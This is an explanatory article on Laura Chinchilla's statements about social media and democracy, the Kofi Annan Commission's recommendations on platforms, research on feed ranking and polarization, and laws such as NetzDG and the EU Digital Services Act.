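# Laura Chinchilla on regulating social media and the responsibility of tech companies for democracy

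## Laura Chinchilla and the Kofi Annan Commission

Laura Chinchilla is a Costa Rican political scientist who served as president of Costa Rica from 2010 to 2014. Since January 2026 she has been president of the Club de Madrid, a forum of democratic former presidents and prime ministers. She has contributed to the debate over social media mostly as chair of the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age (the Commission), which studied how platforms affect elections and published its report in January 2020. A platform is an online service, such as Facebook, YouTube or X, that carries and ranks what its users post. The debate concerns how responsible platform companies should be for the falsehood and hatred that spread on their services, who should write the rules, and how to keep the rules from becoming censorship.

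Chinchilla's own statements on these questions are few and short, and appear in essays, forewords, interviews and panel remarks. The longest text she signed is the Commission's report, which is a collective work, so it is important to distinguish her statements from the Commission's.

### From the presidency to election observation

Earlier in her career, Chinchilla was minister of public security from 1996 to 1998, a congresswoman from 2002 to 2006, and then minister of justice and vice-president until 2008, according to *Laura Chinchilla*, a profile by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body on whose board she once sat. Both International IDEA and the Club de Madrid credit her with promoting digital and open government, but neither lists a measure on social media among her achievements in office. She took up that subject later, as an election observer.

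In 2016 the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the Americas, sent observers to a United States election for the first time, and its secretary-general put Chinchilla in charge of the mission. She led 41 experts and observers from 18 countries, who watched the voting in twelve states and the District of Columbia. In January 2017 she presented the OAS's *Report to the Permanent Council* (2017). Only two short paragraphs concern digital media. The mission judged that social media had played an unprecedented role in the campaign, that purveyors of fake news had found a fast way to spread it, and that a dispute had followed over whether platforms should filter it out. It also noted that the companies had responded by asking users to read critically. The mission recommended stronger disclosure laws for campaign money but made no recommendations about platforms.

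The subject had become central to her work by October 2018, when she headed the OAS mission to Brazil's general election. Mello (2018), in *Spread of fake news in Brazil unprecedented, says OAS*, reported that she called the spread of false news there "unprecedented". She received written allegations that business executives were financing a campaign against the Workers' Party on WhatsApp, and passed them to the electoral authorities and the police. She attributed WhatsApp's influence partly to trust, since the news arrives from "your closest acquaintances". As a remedy, she proposed that voters learn to tell true news from false, with help from universities, the media and civic groups. Mello does not report her calling for new legal duties on the company.

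Three months later she returned to the subject of trust at a public panel at Stanford University, which The Stanford Daily covered in *‘They muzzle technology’* (2019). She told a sceptical questioner that when traditional sources lose their credibility, people believe only family and friends. She also praised what technology had done for Latin American elections, citing fingerprint registration of voters and websites that publish campaign finances. Election authorities run those tools, unlike Facebook or WhatsApp, but the examples help to explain why she usually discusses technology's uses along with its risks.

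### How the Commission worked

Kofi Annan, the former United Nations secretary-general, convened the Commission in 2018 as one of his last initiatives. In an essay that February, Annan (2018) promised recommendations to "reconcile the disruptive tensions" between technological advances and democracy. In May he went to Stanford to recruit members, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *FSI scholars join high-level commission on democracy in the digital age*. He died in August, before the Commission began its work.

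Chinchilla restated Annan's mandate to the members in her foreword to the Kofi Annan Commission's *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020). They were to identify the challenges that digital technologies and platforms pose to electoral integrity around the world, and to develop policy measures to address them. Electoral integrity means that authorities conduct an election by democratic principles, impartially and transparently, throughout the electoral cycle and not only on voting day.

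The published list of members names Annan and the 11 people who did the work. Four of the 11 had led countries: Chinchilla, Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia, Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico and Yves Leterme of Belgium, the vice-chair. Alex Stamos had been chief security officer at Facebook, and Megan Smith had been chief technology officer of the United States. Noeleen Heyzer of Singapore came from the United Nations, Ory Okolloh of Kenya from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, and William Sweeney from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems. Nathaniel Persily is a law professor at Stanford. Stephen Stedman, a political scientist there, served as secretary-general of the Commission and ran its research. Stamos and Ilves also held Stanford posts, so four of the 11 members came from the university, as did part of the secretariat.

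According to the Kofi Annan Foundation, the Commission first met from 14 to 16 January 2019. Its work took about a year. Annan had asked the members to look beyond Europe and the United States. They consulted experts and officials in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and India, met the European Commission, heard from the internet industry, and commissioned research papers from Latin America, Africa and Asia. Some of the concerns they heard fell outside their mandate. Legislators complained, for instance, that social media moves so fast that they have to answer every accusation at once and parliaments have little room to deliberate. The Kofi Annan Commission noted the problem and asked others to study it.

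The Commission's main finding was that newer democracies of the Global South, where polarisation is often high and trust in institutions low, are more open to abuse of the technology. Chinchilla said at the report's launch in Geneva that the consultations had confirmed this, according to Marcucci's *How to Strengthen Democracy in the Digital Age*. In the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World*, Stedman explained how such abuse does damage. Parties accept defeat because they expect to be free to compete again, a condition the Commission calls mutual security. Disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread on purpose, can persuade each side that the other would not let it compete again. Losing then looks permanent, which increases the temptation to cheat or use violence, and this can happen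 even if the false stories never change a vote count.

Facebook and Twitter (now X), two of the companies under study, helped fund the Commission's work, alongside the Austrian government, the Open Society Foundation, the United Nations Foundation and the investor William H. Draper III. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age* states that funders had no say in the findings and that none of them sat on the Commission. This assurance comes from the organiser itself, but the content of the report lends it some support. The Commission wrote that the large platforms had let hate speech and disinformation go viral, had run smear campaigns against critics and had been slow to react, and it wanted governments to force them to share data.

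### What her signature shows

In her foreword, Chinchilla thanked Stedman for supervising the research and consultations and "for his role in drafting the report". The acknowledgements also credit two researchers, Laura Jakli and Samantha Bradshaw, with contributing greatly to the drafting and revising. The Freeman Spogli Institute reported that Persily had predicted at the outset that members would disagree about both the problem and the solution, and that this would force them to build a consensus.

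A chair who signs such a document accepts it as a whole and agrees to defend it. Chinchilla's signature is therefore evidence of her overall views, but only weak evidence of what she thought about any one of the 13 recommendations, since she may have argued for it, conceded it or had no strong opinion. In Geneva, she presented the Commission's activities and its reasons for focusing on elections, while Persily summarised the recommendations.

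Chinchilla's own position in the foreword was that protecting elections will require new policies and actions "from technological platforms, governments and citizens", a list to which she later added electoral authorities and the traditional media. She took no position on the more contested charges against social media, reporting only that some people claim it polarises debate and others that it creates echo chambers, in which people meet only opinions like their own.

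### "Digital Dangers to Democracy"

A year earlier, as the Commission prepared to start, Chinchilla had written in her own name and with fewer reservations. She named four challenges in *Digital Dangers to Democracy*, a January 2019 essay for the commentary service Project Syndicate.

Chinchilla began with "the rise of an election interference industry". She wrote that consulting firms were already pitching clients on how social media, fake news and micro-targeting (tailoring messages to small groups of voters) could sway elections, and she expected customers from both sides of politics. She asked how other countries would fare if outsiders could influence an election in one as powerful as the United States. The Kofi Annan Commission also found such firms at work in many countries, but it was less convinced of their influence. It thought the techniques of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy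 that misused Facebook data in the 2016 American campaign, had been less effective than their reputation suggested.

Chinchilla also worried about voice-controlled home assistants such as Google Home, Alexa and Siri. An assistant reads out a single result instead of offering a page of results to compare, as a search engine does. She called this "ultra-curation" and predicted that people would search, investigate and discuss less, which would give a few companies still more power over what the public knows and believes. She was also concerned about deepfakes, videos that artificial intelligence synthesises to look authentic. She imagined how fast a fake video would spread if it showed the Iranian president ordering preparations for an invasion of Israel. Her larger fear was that people would trust all video less, so that voters could no longer tell what is real in politics.

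The last challenge was encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipients can read. As Chinchilla said, WhatsApp, which had more than 1.5 billion monthly users at the time, protects citizens who organise against murderous regimes. But the same secrecy hides the source of rumours and incitement, which makes WhatsApp a difficult case for any theory of platforms' duties to the public.

Two of these were forecasts, and both have come true at least as far as the technology goes. The single answer came mostly from chatbots, which she did not mention. ChatGPT, for example, which OpenAI released in November 2022, replies to a question with one composed text. In January 2020 the Commission's example of manipulated video was still a crude edit that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk, and the Commission wrote that deepfakes "might" change matters. By 2025 the public could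 produce realistic video with sound from a typed description, using tools such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. She also predicted that people would inquire less and would stop trusting video in general, but the technology by itself does not show that either has happened.

Chinchilla's essay diagnosed the threats and called for "managing and containing" them, but it proposed no law or company rule. Two months later she came closer to the question of regulation in her foreword to Bandeira's *Disinformation in Democracies* (2019), a study of the 2018 elections in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia written with four colleagues. She wrote that laws were out of date because technology was evolving faster than the rules against online abuse. She also asked how society could protect freedom of expression while combating disinformation, but left the question open. Disinformation was still a topic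 when she met journalists in January 2026 as the new president of the Club de Madrid, according to the organization's *Laura Chinchilla meets with the press in Madrid*.

### How platforms rank and moderate posts

Arguments about what platforms owe the public focus on two things platforms do with posts. The first is ranking them. A large platform holds far more material than anyone could read, so software decides what each user sees first. In simplified terms, the software estimates how likely a user is to click on, comment on, share or keep watching each post, and puts the likeliest at the top. It uses the user's reactions to make its next estimates. In 2020, the Kofi Annan Commission said that algorithms and users jointly produce the outcome, and that platforms are designed this way because attention brings in advertising revenue.

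Suppose two posts appear on the eve of an election, one giving the correct opening hours of polling stations and the other an invented story about stolen ballots. The story angers people, who comment on it and share it. The platform's software then shows it to more users, some of whom also react. This extra reach is called algorithmic amplification. It can happen without anyone at the company intending to spread a falsehood, because the software promotes posts that get attention and people are drawn to vivid stories. Others can also exploit the system deliberately, using networks of fake accounts to like and share a post so that it looks popular and the platform shows it to real users.

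Content moderation is the enforcement of rules about what users may post. Software or a user flags a post, and then a program or a human moderator checks it against the rules. The company can delete the post, add information to counter its claim, demote it by leaving it up but ranking it lower, or ban the account. Demotion makes moderation and ranking hard to separate in practice, because a post can remain available and still reach almost nobody.

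Moderators remove some acceptable posts and leave up some harmful ones. The Commission considered it nearly impossible to separate hate speech cleanly from other offensive language, and found automatic detection imprecise, inconsistent and especially limited in languages other than English. Human reviewers in Silicon Valley may not know enough about the politics or religion of a distant country to judge what a post there means. Measures milder than removal can also mislead readers. When platforms marked some stories as "disputed", readers tended to take the unmarked ones as more accurate, including those that nobody had checked.

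## How far platforms are responsible for harmful content and its spread

A platform company might be held responsible for hosting a harmful post, for amplifying it, or for failing to act once it knows of the harm. When a user posts the invented story about stolen ballots, for example, the company stores it and lets others open it, usually without any employee knowing it exists. The company's software may then show it to 100,000 people instead of 100. If election officials report the story, employees have to decide whether to leave it up. Someone could excuse the company for hosting the story but still blame it for amplifying the story or ignoring the officials. Chinchilla does not separate these three kinds of responsibility in her essays, which is one reason her statements can look inconsistent.

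### "A mere platform"

Chinchilla (2019) gave her fullest answer in *Post-Truth Politics Afflicts the Global South, Too*, an essay published that October in the international edition of The New York Times. She started from Aristotle's idea that speech lets people work out together what is harmful and what is just. She wrote that elections depend on this ability and that she was worried about it. Fact-checkers in India had estimated that misinformation rose by 40 percent during the parliamentary elections. In Nigeria, false reports of violence had circulated about polling stations in opposition strongholds. She also credited social media with helping protesters in Hong Kong and Puerto Rico.

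Chinchilla argues that fake news and hate speech are as old as news and speech, though digital technology has made both more common and more visible. Every such post comes from a citizen, an organisation, a government agency, a party or a company. Social media may reproduce or magnify the content but does not create it, and in that sense is "a mere platform". She sees social media as a reflection of the citizens a society has raised, so if people dislike what they see, "polishing the mirror may not be enough". In her view, how well a society copes with such content depends on the quality of its public conversation, which rests on education, human development and the strength of its institutions.

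Chinchilla wrote that fixing platforms may leave the main problem in place, but she did not claim that platforms have no responsibility. She did not say whether governments should impose duties on them. She observed that some countries were considering how to hold companies accountable for harmful content, and that this would start necessary debates about privacy, economic freedom and free speech.

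Chinchilla's premise about education and institutions is plausible but hard to test. One study collected by the Kofi Annan Commission classified a third of the links that Swedish Twitter users shared as "junk news", meaning conspiratorial or highly partisan material below professional standards. The figure for Twitter content about Brazil's 2018 election was 1.2 percent. If good schools and strong institutions kept junk news out of circulation, one would expect Sweden to have the lower figure. This does not refute Chinchilla, because she was writing about how well people judge what they read, not how much junk news reaches them. Brazilians were also sharing a good deal of it on WhatsApp, which the Twitter figure does not cover.

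The inference that a company is "a mere platform" because others wrote the content is weaker. Blaming the author does not reduce the company's responsibility for what it does with the content. If a radio station reads out an anonymous libel every hour, the station is to blame for broadcasting it, even though the writer is to blame for the libel itself.

### Ranking as the company's own act

Platforms select what users see rather than simply mirroring what people post. Researchers can study the effect of this selection on X, where users can choose between an algorithmic feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following, which shows posts from the accounts they follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that each of several hundred Americans would have seen in each feed in 2023. Posts from news organisations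 were 58 percent less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27 percent more common. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by about 20 percent and of liberal posts by about 3 percent.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's algorithmic feed amplified toxic content by 39 percent and polarizing content by 32 percent compared with the chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which studied Twitter before it became X, found that the algorithm concentrated attention on fewer accounts, above all that of the platform's owner, Elon Musk.

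A feed reflects the company's choices as well as its users' tastes. Users' clicks do train the ranking, so a company could argue that the feed still reflects their appetites, if not their opinions. But the people in the 2023 study had chosen to follow the news outlets whose posts X then showed them less often. The company also chose to rank posts by expected attention when it could have ranked them by date or something else. The Commission likewise rejected the idea that ranking is neutral, writing in January 2020 that "Algorithms are not neutral technologies".

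### The Commission's allocation of blame

That sentence comes from the Kofi Annan Commission's report, whose foreword Chinchilla signed three months after her essay. The Commission blamed four groups. It said platforms had let hate speech and disinformation go viral and had denied evidence that their products were abetting violence. Candidates and elected leaders had used social media to stir up hatred. Some political consultants had turned election manipulation into an international business, and traditional media had often repeated disinformation instead of challenging it.

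The Commission wrote that the platforms had "rushed their products" into Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Kenya without considering how people would use them in divided countries with a history of violence, and had then been far too slow to respond. In Myanmar, government operatives flooded Facebook with calls for the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya minority, which contributed to the displacement of 700,000 people. In Sri Lanka, anti-Muslim posts in March 2018 fuelled attacks in which mobs burned several hundred houses and businesses. On this account, a company can be at fault before any harmful content is posted if it enters a dangerous market without moderators who understand the country.

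Chinchilla could sign the Commission's report without contradicting her essay, because she had claimed only that repairing platforms may not be enough. The essay and the report largely agree on causes. The Commission also traced polarization and distrust to developments older than social media, such as rising inequality, and called preventing extreme polarization "an important first line of defense". But it added that a country's vulnerability "does not in any way exonerate the platforms", a qualification missing from the essay.

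The phrase "a mere platform" is harder to reconcile with the statement that algorithms are not neutral. The two conflict if "mere" means that the platform is a passive carrier, but not if it means only that the platform is not the author. The essay's next sentence is about who produced the content, which favours the latter reading. Chinchilla is not known to have explained how the two fit together.

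Her emphasis has not changed since the essay. In April 2025 she discussed the decline of democracy in the Americas with the communication scholar Silvio Waisbord at an online meeting, which the Inter American Press Association (2025) summarized in *Authoritarianism Advances When Democracy Fails to Respond*. She said that nearly 75 percent of Latin Americans believe their governments serve elites, that more than half feel unsafe in their daily lives, and that only 13 percent trust political parties. She proposed reforming the state so that governments could meet people's needs in time. The summary includes no remark by her about platforms. It is short, so she may have made one, but the causes it reports are all failures of government and representation.

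### What amplification does to polarization

How responsible platforms are for amplifying content depends partly on the effects. The Commission's main concern was affective polarization, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for those of another. It concluded in 2020 that social media intensifies polarization but does not cause it on a large scale. In the United States, for instance, polarization had been rising since the 1970s, and partisan cable news and radio had contributed to it before most people were online.

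The Commission could not reach a conclusion about the role of algorithms. One study had found that YouTube's recommendations leaned slightly towards increasingly radical videos, while another suggested that extremist videos had multiplied because viewers wanted them. Researchers could not easily separate what people chose from what the software recommended. Companies had not released the data that would have helped, so the Commission wanted governments to compel access.

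Researchers have since run experiments on real feeds. In the first large ones, during the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change what some users of both services saw. They gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on polarization.

Results changed when researchers reranked feeds themselves and targeted hostile posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which identified posts showing partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules, such as support for political violence. After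 three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Each shift is roughly as large as the change over three years of rising hostility in the United States. However, the margins of error are wide, and for the warmer group they range from almost no effect to about four degrees.

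Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 American election, they gave 9,386 people either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. One alternative moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable outlets. Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The team found no effect on support for partisan violence or on knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and reported somewhat worse experiences.

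In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Neither feed changed affective polarization. But among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative opinions. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching to the chronological feed did not shift opinions the other way. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed. This may also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect, since they too switched the algorithm off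 for people who had long been using it. However, the two groups in the X study had chosen different feeds beforehand and may have differed in other ways.

These findings support the Commission's judgement that social media intensifies polarization without being its main cause. Blaming a company for amplification makes sense only if it could have ranked posts differently, and the experiments show that it could have done so without people using the platform much less. The effects of one or two degrees also give Chinchilla some support, because even a much better feed would leave most of the hostility in place. All three studies took place in the United States, so they cannot show what ranking did in Myanmar or Sri Lanka.

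### WhatsApp, where the company cannot read the messages

Harmful content is hardest to police in private messaging. In her October 2019 essay, Chinchilla wrote that India, Nigeria and Brazil all relied heavily on WhatsApp, and that encryption makes such services "virtually impossible" to monitor, unlike Facebook. As in her January essay, she weighed users' privacy against the protection that encryption gives to falsehoods, and she did not say which should take priority.

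Rumours on WhatsApp incited lynch mobs in India that killed dozens of people, according to the Kofi Annan Commission. In Brazil, researchers examined the 50 most-shared images in public WhatsApp groups around the 2018 election and found that only four contained factual information. Researchers doing similar work in India classified as divisive and conspiratorial a third of the images shared by the governing Bharatiya Janata Party and a quarter of those shared by the rival Indian National Congress. Researchers could see these images because the groups were open to outsiders, and nobody knows whether family chats contain similar material.

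WhatsApp bears little responsibility for hosting harmful messages, since it delivers them much as a postal service delivers sealed letters. It also cannot be at fault for ignoring a harmful message unless a recipient reports it. Its responsibility for amplification is less clear. People spread rumours by forwarding them, and no algorithm ranks the messages in a chat. But the company decides how many chats a user can forward a message to at once and how large a group can grow, and both affect how fast a rumour spreads.

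WhatsApp has changed these settings. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) lists several measures, including limits on forwarding, limits on group size, and labels on messages forwarded many times. None of them requires the company to read messages, because the app can count how often a message is forwarded without knowing its content. The forwarding limits were already in place when Chinchilla wrote her essay, though she did not mention them. That September, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) examined how well they worked. The limits suggest that encryption rules out a company's responsibility for judging content, but not for how fast its service lets that content spread.

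### Recommendation 12: human review of viral posts

The Commission's main proposal on amplification, Recommendation 12, asks platforms to build systems that give early warning of disinformation, foreign meddling in elections, violence, hate crimes, threats against women and attempts to keep people from voting. Software would flag threatening posts and accounts before they went viral, and human moderators would review these along with anything that reached a certain level of virality. Platforms would also hire more experts who know the local language and culture, so that reviewers could tell a threat from a joke. No separate comment by Chinchilla on this proposal was found.

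If a platform set the threshold at 50,000 views, moderators could ignore the millions of posts that almost nobody sees and concentrate on the few thousand that might affect an election. The company's duty would then grow with the reach its own software helped create, which answers the objection that no company can check everything it hosts. The Commission did not say what the threshold should be or what the reviewer should do with a false post. A campaign could also stay below any threshold by posting many versions of the same lie.

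On a public feed, the company can read a post, measure its reach and slow its spread while a moderator decides what to do. In an encrypted chat, it can count and limit forwards, but it can't read the messages or show them to a moderator. To apply the whole recommendation there, WhatsApp would have to weaken its encryption or scan messages on people's phones. Either step would threaten the protection encryption gives citizens organising against murderous regimes, which Chinchilla had valued in January 2019. The Commission asked for neither step in its 13 recommendations.

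Tiplines are a partial solution. Users can forward doubtful messages to these numbers for fact-checkers to examine, so the recipient decides what an outsider may read. Users can then share corrections in the same chats. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* cites research from 2022 in which WhatsApp users often passed on corrections that came from people close to them. So the trust in close acquaintances that Chinchilla had blamed for the spread of rumours in Brazil can also help to correct them. But a tipline works only if somebody in the chat doubts the message, and people have less reason to doubt one that comes from a friend.

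## Company rules, state regulation and the risk of censorship

Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce the rules for their own services. Under state regulation, a law sets companies' duties and a public authority or court enforces them. For example, a platform can choose to have people review viral posts, or a law can require it to. Self-regulation leaves decisions about public debate to businesses that sell advertising, while state regulation gives some of those decisions to governments, which may want to silence their critics.

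Chinchilla has said little about how to choose between company rules and state regulation. In *Democracia y pandemia*, a lecture published by Mexico's National Electoral Institute, Chinchilla (2023) described an "infodemia", a crisis of disinformation that had arrived with the rapid growth of social media and worsened the pandemic's effects on democratic institutions. She proposed civic education and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions, but no rule for platforms. Stanford PACS, a research centre at the university, reported that policy measures were on the agenda of the Stanford panel of January 2019, but did not attribute any proposal to her.

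In June 2013, while president, Chinchilla sued a hotel owner over remarks about her on his personal Facebook page and announced that she would sue anyone who defamed her on social media. The Tico Times' *Social media users push back after Costa Rica's Chinchilla announces Facebook defamation* (2013) reported that the suit angered users, who said it called the country's reputation for free expression into question. A court later threw it out in a preliminary ruling, according to The Tico Times' *Internet Freedom*. Chinchilla sued the author and not Facebook, which fits her later view of social media as "a mere platform". She also asked a judge to decide, whereas some laws that governments have passed since let an offended politician complain directly to the company, which then has a day to respond.

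### Three models and their faults

The Kofi Annan Commission compared three approaches to hate speech online. In the United States, the constitution protects such speech, and the law shields platforms from liability for almost everything users post, so companies make their own rules. The Commission objected that moderators know too little about distant countries, and that outsiders can hardly see how companies reach their decisions or hold them to account.

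The European Union put public pressure on platforms but had no regulator to enforce removals. Platforms there already had to take down illegal content once someone notified them. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube also signed a code of conduct, promising to ban hate speech in their own guidelines and to review most valid complaints within 24 hours. By early 2019, companies were assessing 89 percent of flagged content in that time, according to *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019), a report for the Danish think tank Justitia. That figure doesn't show whether the assessments were accurate. Civil liberties groups complained that the code left too much to the companies' discretion.

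Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, set legal deadlines for social networks with more than two million registered users. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove clearly unlawful posts and seven days to remove other unlawful ones, and it risked a fine of up to 50 million euros. The Commission objected mainly to over-removal, in which a company deletes lawful posts because it fears a penalty for leaving unlawful ones up.

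The Commission also thought that none of these models could deal with hate speech from leading politicians, and it did not offer a solution. If a candidate campaigns partly by insulting a minority, a company that deletes the insults interferes in the election, and so does a government that orders it to delete them.

### How a deadline and a fine produce over-removal

Suppose a user writes that a mayor "stole" money meant for a school, and the mayor reports the post as defamation. The post's legality may depend on whether the accusation is true and whether readers would take "stole" literally. A moderator with hundreds of other complaints cannot investigate that. The company risks a fine if it leaves up an unlawful post, but if it deletes a lawful one, it loses only one post among billions and annoys one user.

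Let *p* be the probability that a post is unlawful, *F* the penalty the company expects for leaving an unlawful post up, and *c* its cost for deleting a lawful one. Deleting the post costs less than leaving it up whenever *pF* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*c* + *F*). If *F* equals *c*, the company deletes only posts that are more likely unlawful than not. If *F* is nine times *c*, it deletes any post with more than a 10 percent chance of being unlawful. A higher fine lowers this threshold. A shorter deadline gives moderators less time to resolve their doubts, so more lawful posts stay above the threshold and are deleted.

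The companies' figures show that they left most of the reported content online. In the first half of 2020, Facebook removed 38 percent of the content reported under NetzDG, YouTube 23 percent and Twitter 16 percent, according to *The Digital Berlin Wall*, Justitia's follow-up report (Mchangama and Alkiviadou 2020). Germany's justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, concluded there was no evidence of over-blocking. The digital-rights group EFF thought the law seemed to cause takedowns of innocuous posts, but fewer than critics had feared. Some complaints were trivial. A Facebook lawyer told Mchangama and Fiss about a comment on dirty towels at a gym, which the owner might regard as defamation.

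Mchangama and Alkiviadou replied that the official figures leave out most of the effect. Platforms delete far more under their own standards than under national law, and those standards can be stricter than the law. Facebook removed 2.5 million items of hate speech in the first quarter of 2018 and 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020. Pressure from NetzDG may have contributed to the increase, but these totals are not specific to Germany, and Facebook had also improved its detection software and widened its definition of hate speech. Researchers cannot determine how many of the deleted posts were lawful because the companies do not publish them.

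### How other governments copied the law

Members of Russia's ruling party submitted a bill with a 24-hour limit for removing content less than two weeks after Germany adopted NetzDG, and cited the German law in their explanatory note. In 2019 Vladimir Putin signed laws against "unreliable information" and "blatant disrespect" for the state online. Venezuela's law against hatred, passed in late 2017, required networks to remove hateful posts within six hours of publication and made users liable to 10 to 20 years in prison. An official of Venezuela's constitutional assembly defended the law by pointing to Germany's fines. Chinchilla said in *Democracia y pandemia* that Venezuela had stopped being a democracy years earlier.

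Countries that imitated NetzDG kept the deadline and the penalty but changed what counts as unlawful and who decides. NetzDG enforced German laws that independent courts interpret, although some of those laws, such as the ban on defaming religions, conflict with international standards. Malaysia's 2018 law covered any news that was "wholly or partly false". A court there convicted a man who had said in a YouTube video that the police took 50 minutes to reach a shooting, when the police said they took eight. Kenya's guidelines of July 2017 gave platforms 24 hours to close accounts that spread "undesirable" political content, and required prior approval of political messages. Kenya did not cite NetzDG, but its guidelines show how the same method can restrict speech during an election campaign.

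By 2020 Justitia counted at least 25 countries whose laws or bills followed the template of Germany's NetzDG. That number is too high as a measure of Germany's influence. Nine of the first 13 countries on the list had cited NetzDG, but only four of the 11 added in 2020 had, and five of those 11 had no direct link to it. Mchangama and Fiss acknowledged that some of these governments already censored the internet harshly and might have tightened their rules anyway. Germany mainly gave them a respectable precedent. France's version failed on constitutional grounds, and Malaysia repealed its law after a change of government.

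### Internet shutdowns

A government that cannot make a platform delete posts can block the platform instead. The Kofi Annan Commission treated internet shutdowns as the extreme form of control over information. By its count, about half of the world's shutdowns had taken place in India, and more than a dozen African countries had disrupted access during elections or periods of dissent. Shutdowns between 2015 and 2017 cost ten sub-Saharan countries an estimated $235 million.

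Before Uganda's 2016 election, the electoral commission cut off Facebook and Twitter while the state held two presidential candidates under house arrest. In 2019 the authorities in Benin barred candidates from five opposition parties, then blocked the whole internet on election day. Sri Lanka had a better reason to block social media after the Easter bombings of 2019, since anti-Muslim posts had fuelled mob violence there a year earlier. But people who wanted to spread hatred got around the block with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Others lost a source of news in a country where the press was weak.

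### Recommendations 8, 9 and 11

The Commission was wary of laws against false content. It observed that more than 40 governments had proposed or introduced "fake news" laws since 2016, although researchers still knew little about who shares disinformation or how it affects people. Three of its recommendations instead address political advertising and information that platforms do not share. Chinchilla has apparently not commented on them individually.

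In Recommendation 8, the Commission asked governments to define political advertising in law. Platforms would have to publish each ad with the buyer's real identity, the price and the criteria for choosing its audience. The law would also set a minimum audience size. Without one, a campaign can promise higher pensions to 500 retired people and lower pension spending to 500 young taxpayers, and neither group will learn of the other promise. Finally, the Commission wanted a pause in digital political ads for at least 48 hours before an election, because opponents have no time to answer a false ad that appears the night before.

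Under Recommendation 9, governments would compel platforms to give certified academic institutions privacy-protected data, so that researchers could check, for instance, whether algorithms favour extremism. Platforms would also have to report how much hate speech users complain about and which groups it targets. They would have to label automated accounts (bots) or pay a penalty. Recommendation 11 asks the companies themselves to let users choose whether to see political ads, to name the people who fund each ad, and to sell ads only to campaigns that have pledged to avoid deceptive practices.

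These proposals mostly regulate transparency and advertising. None calls for platforms to delete ordinary users' opinions, and the Commission warned against making profit-seeking companies "arbiters of truth". The proposals still restrict speech in several ways. The 48-hour pause stops honest ads along with false ones, and a minimum audience size might keep a village candidate from advertising only to the village. These limits would mainly hurt poorer campaigns because, as the Commission noted, digital ads help candidates who cannot afford television.

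Defining a political ad is also difficult. The Commission mentioned a razor ad about sexual harassment and a beer ad with a favourable message about immigration. The rules could also cover newspapers that pay to promote their political reporting. A narrow definition would miss the ads about divisive issues that Russian operatives bought in 2016, many of which named no candidate.

The pledge in Recommendation 11 comes closest to regulating opinions. It rules out "manipulated imagery" and fabricated material, so a company would have to judge whether an edited picture of a candidate is deception or satire. The penalty for unlabelled bots could also lead to a mild form of over-removal, because a platform that is penalised for missing a bot but not for mislabelling a person will label doubtful accounts as automated. The Commission wanted labels partly to avoid a worse restriction, a ban on anonymity.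 It considered anonymity essential for people in countries that do not protect their rights.

### European law after NetzDG

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since 17 February 2024 and has replaced Germany's NetzDG. The German digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the end of the national law, which it called botched. HateAid, a German group that campaigns against online hate, expected in its statement *Mixed feelings* (2024) that users in countries that had lacked such rules would benefit but that users in Germany would face setbacks.

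The new act changes platforms' incentives to remove too much. It sets no 24-hour limit, and it requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and a way to appeal, which gives them more reason to avoid wrongful deletions. The penalties, however, can be much larger. They reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm CMS's *DSA News Hub*, so a company with a turnover of 100 billion euros could owe six billion. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur (2024), the regulator that took over supervision that May, announced that it could fine "systematic violations".

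In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, its first fine under the act. It found that X's paid blue check marks misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The last two findings concern duties much like those in Recommendations 8 and 9. None of the three findings required the Commission to judge an opinion, though the American vice-president, JD Vance, had described the expected fine as punishment for refusing to censor.

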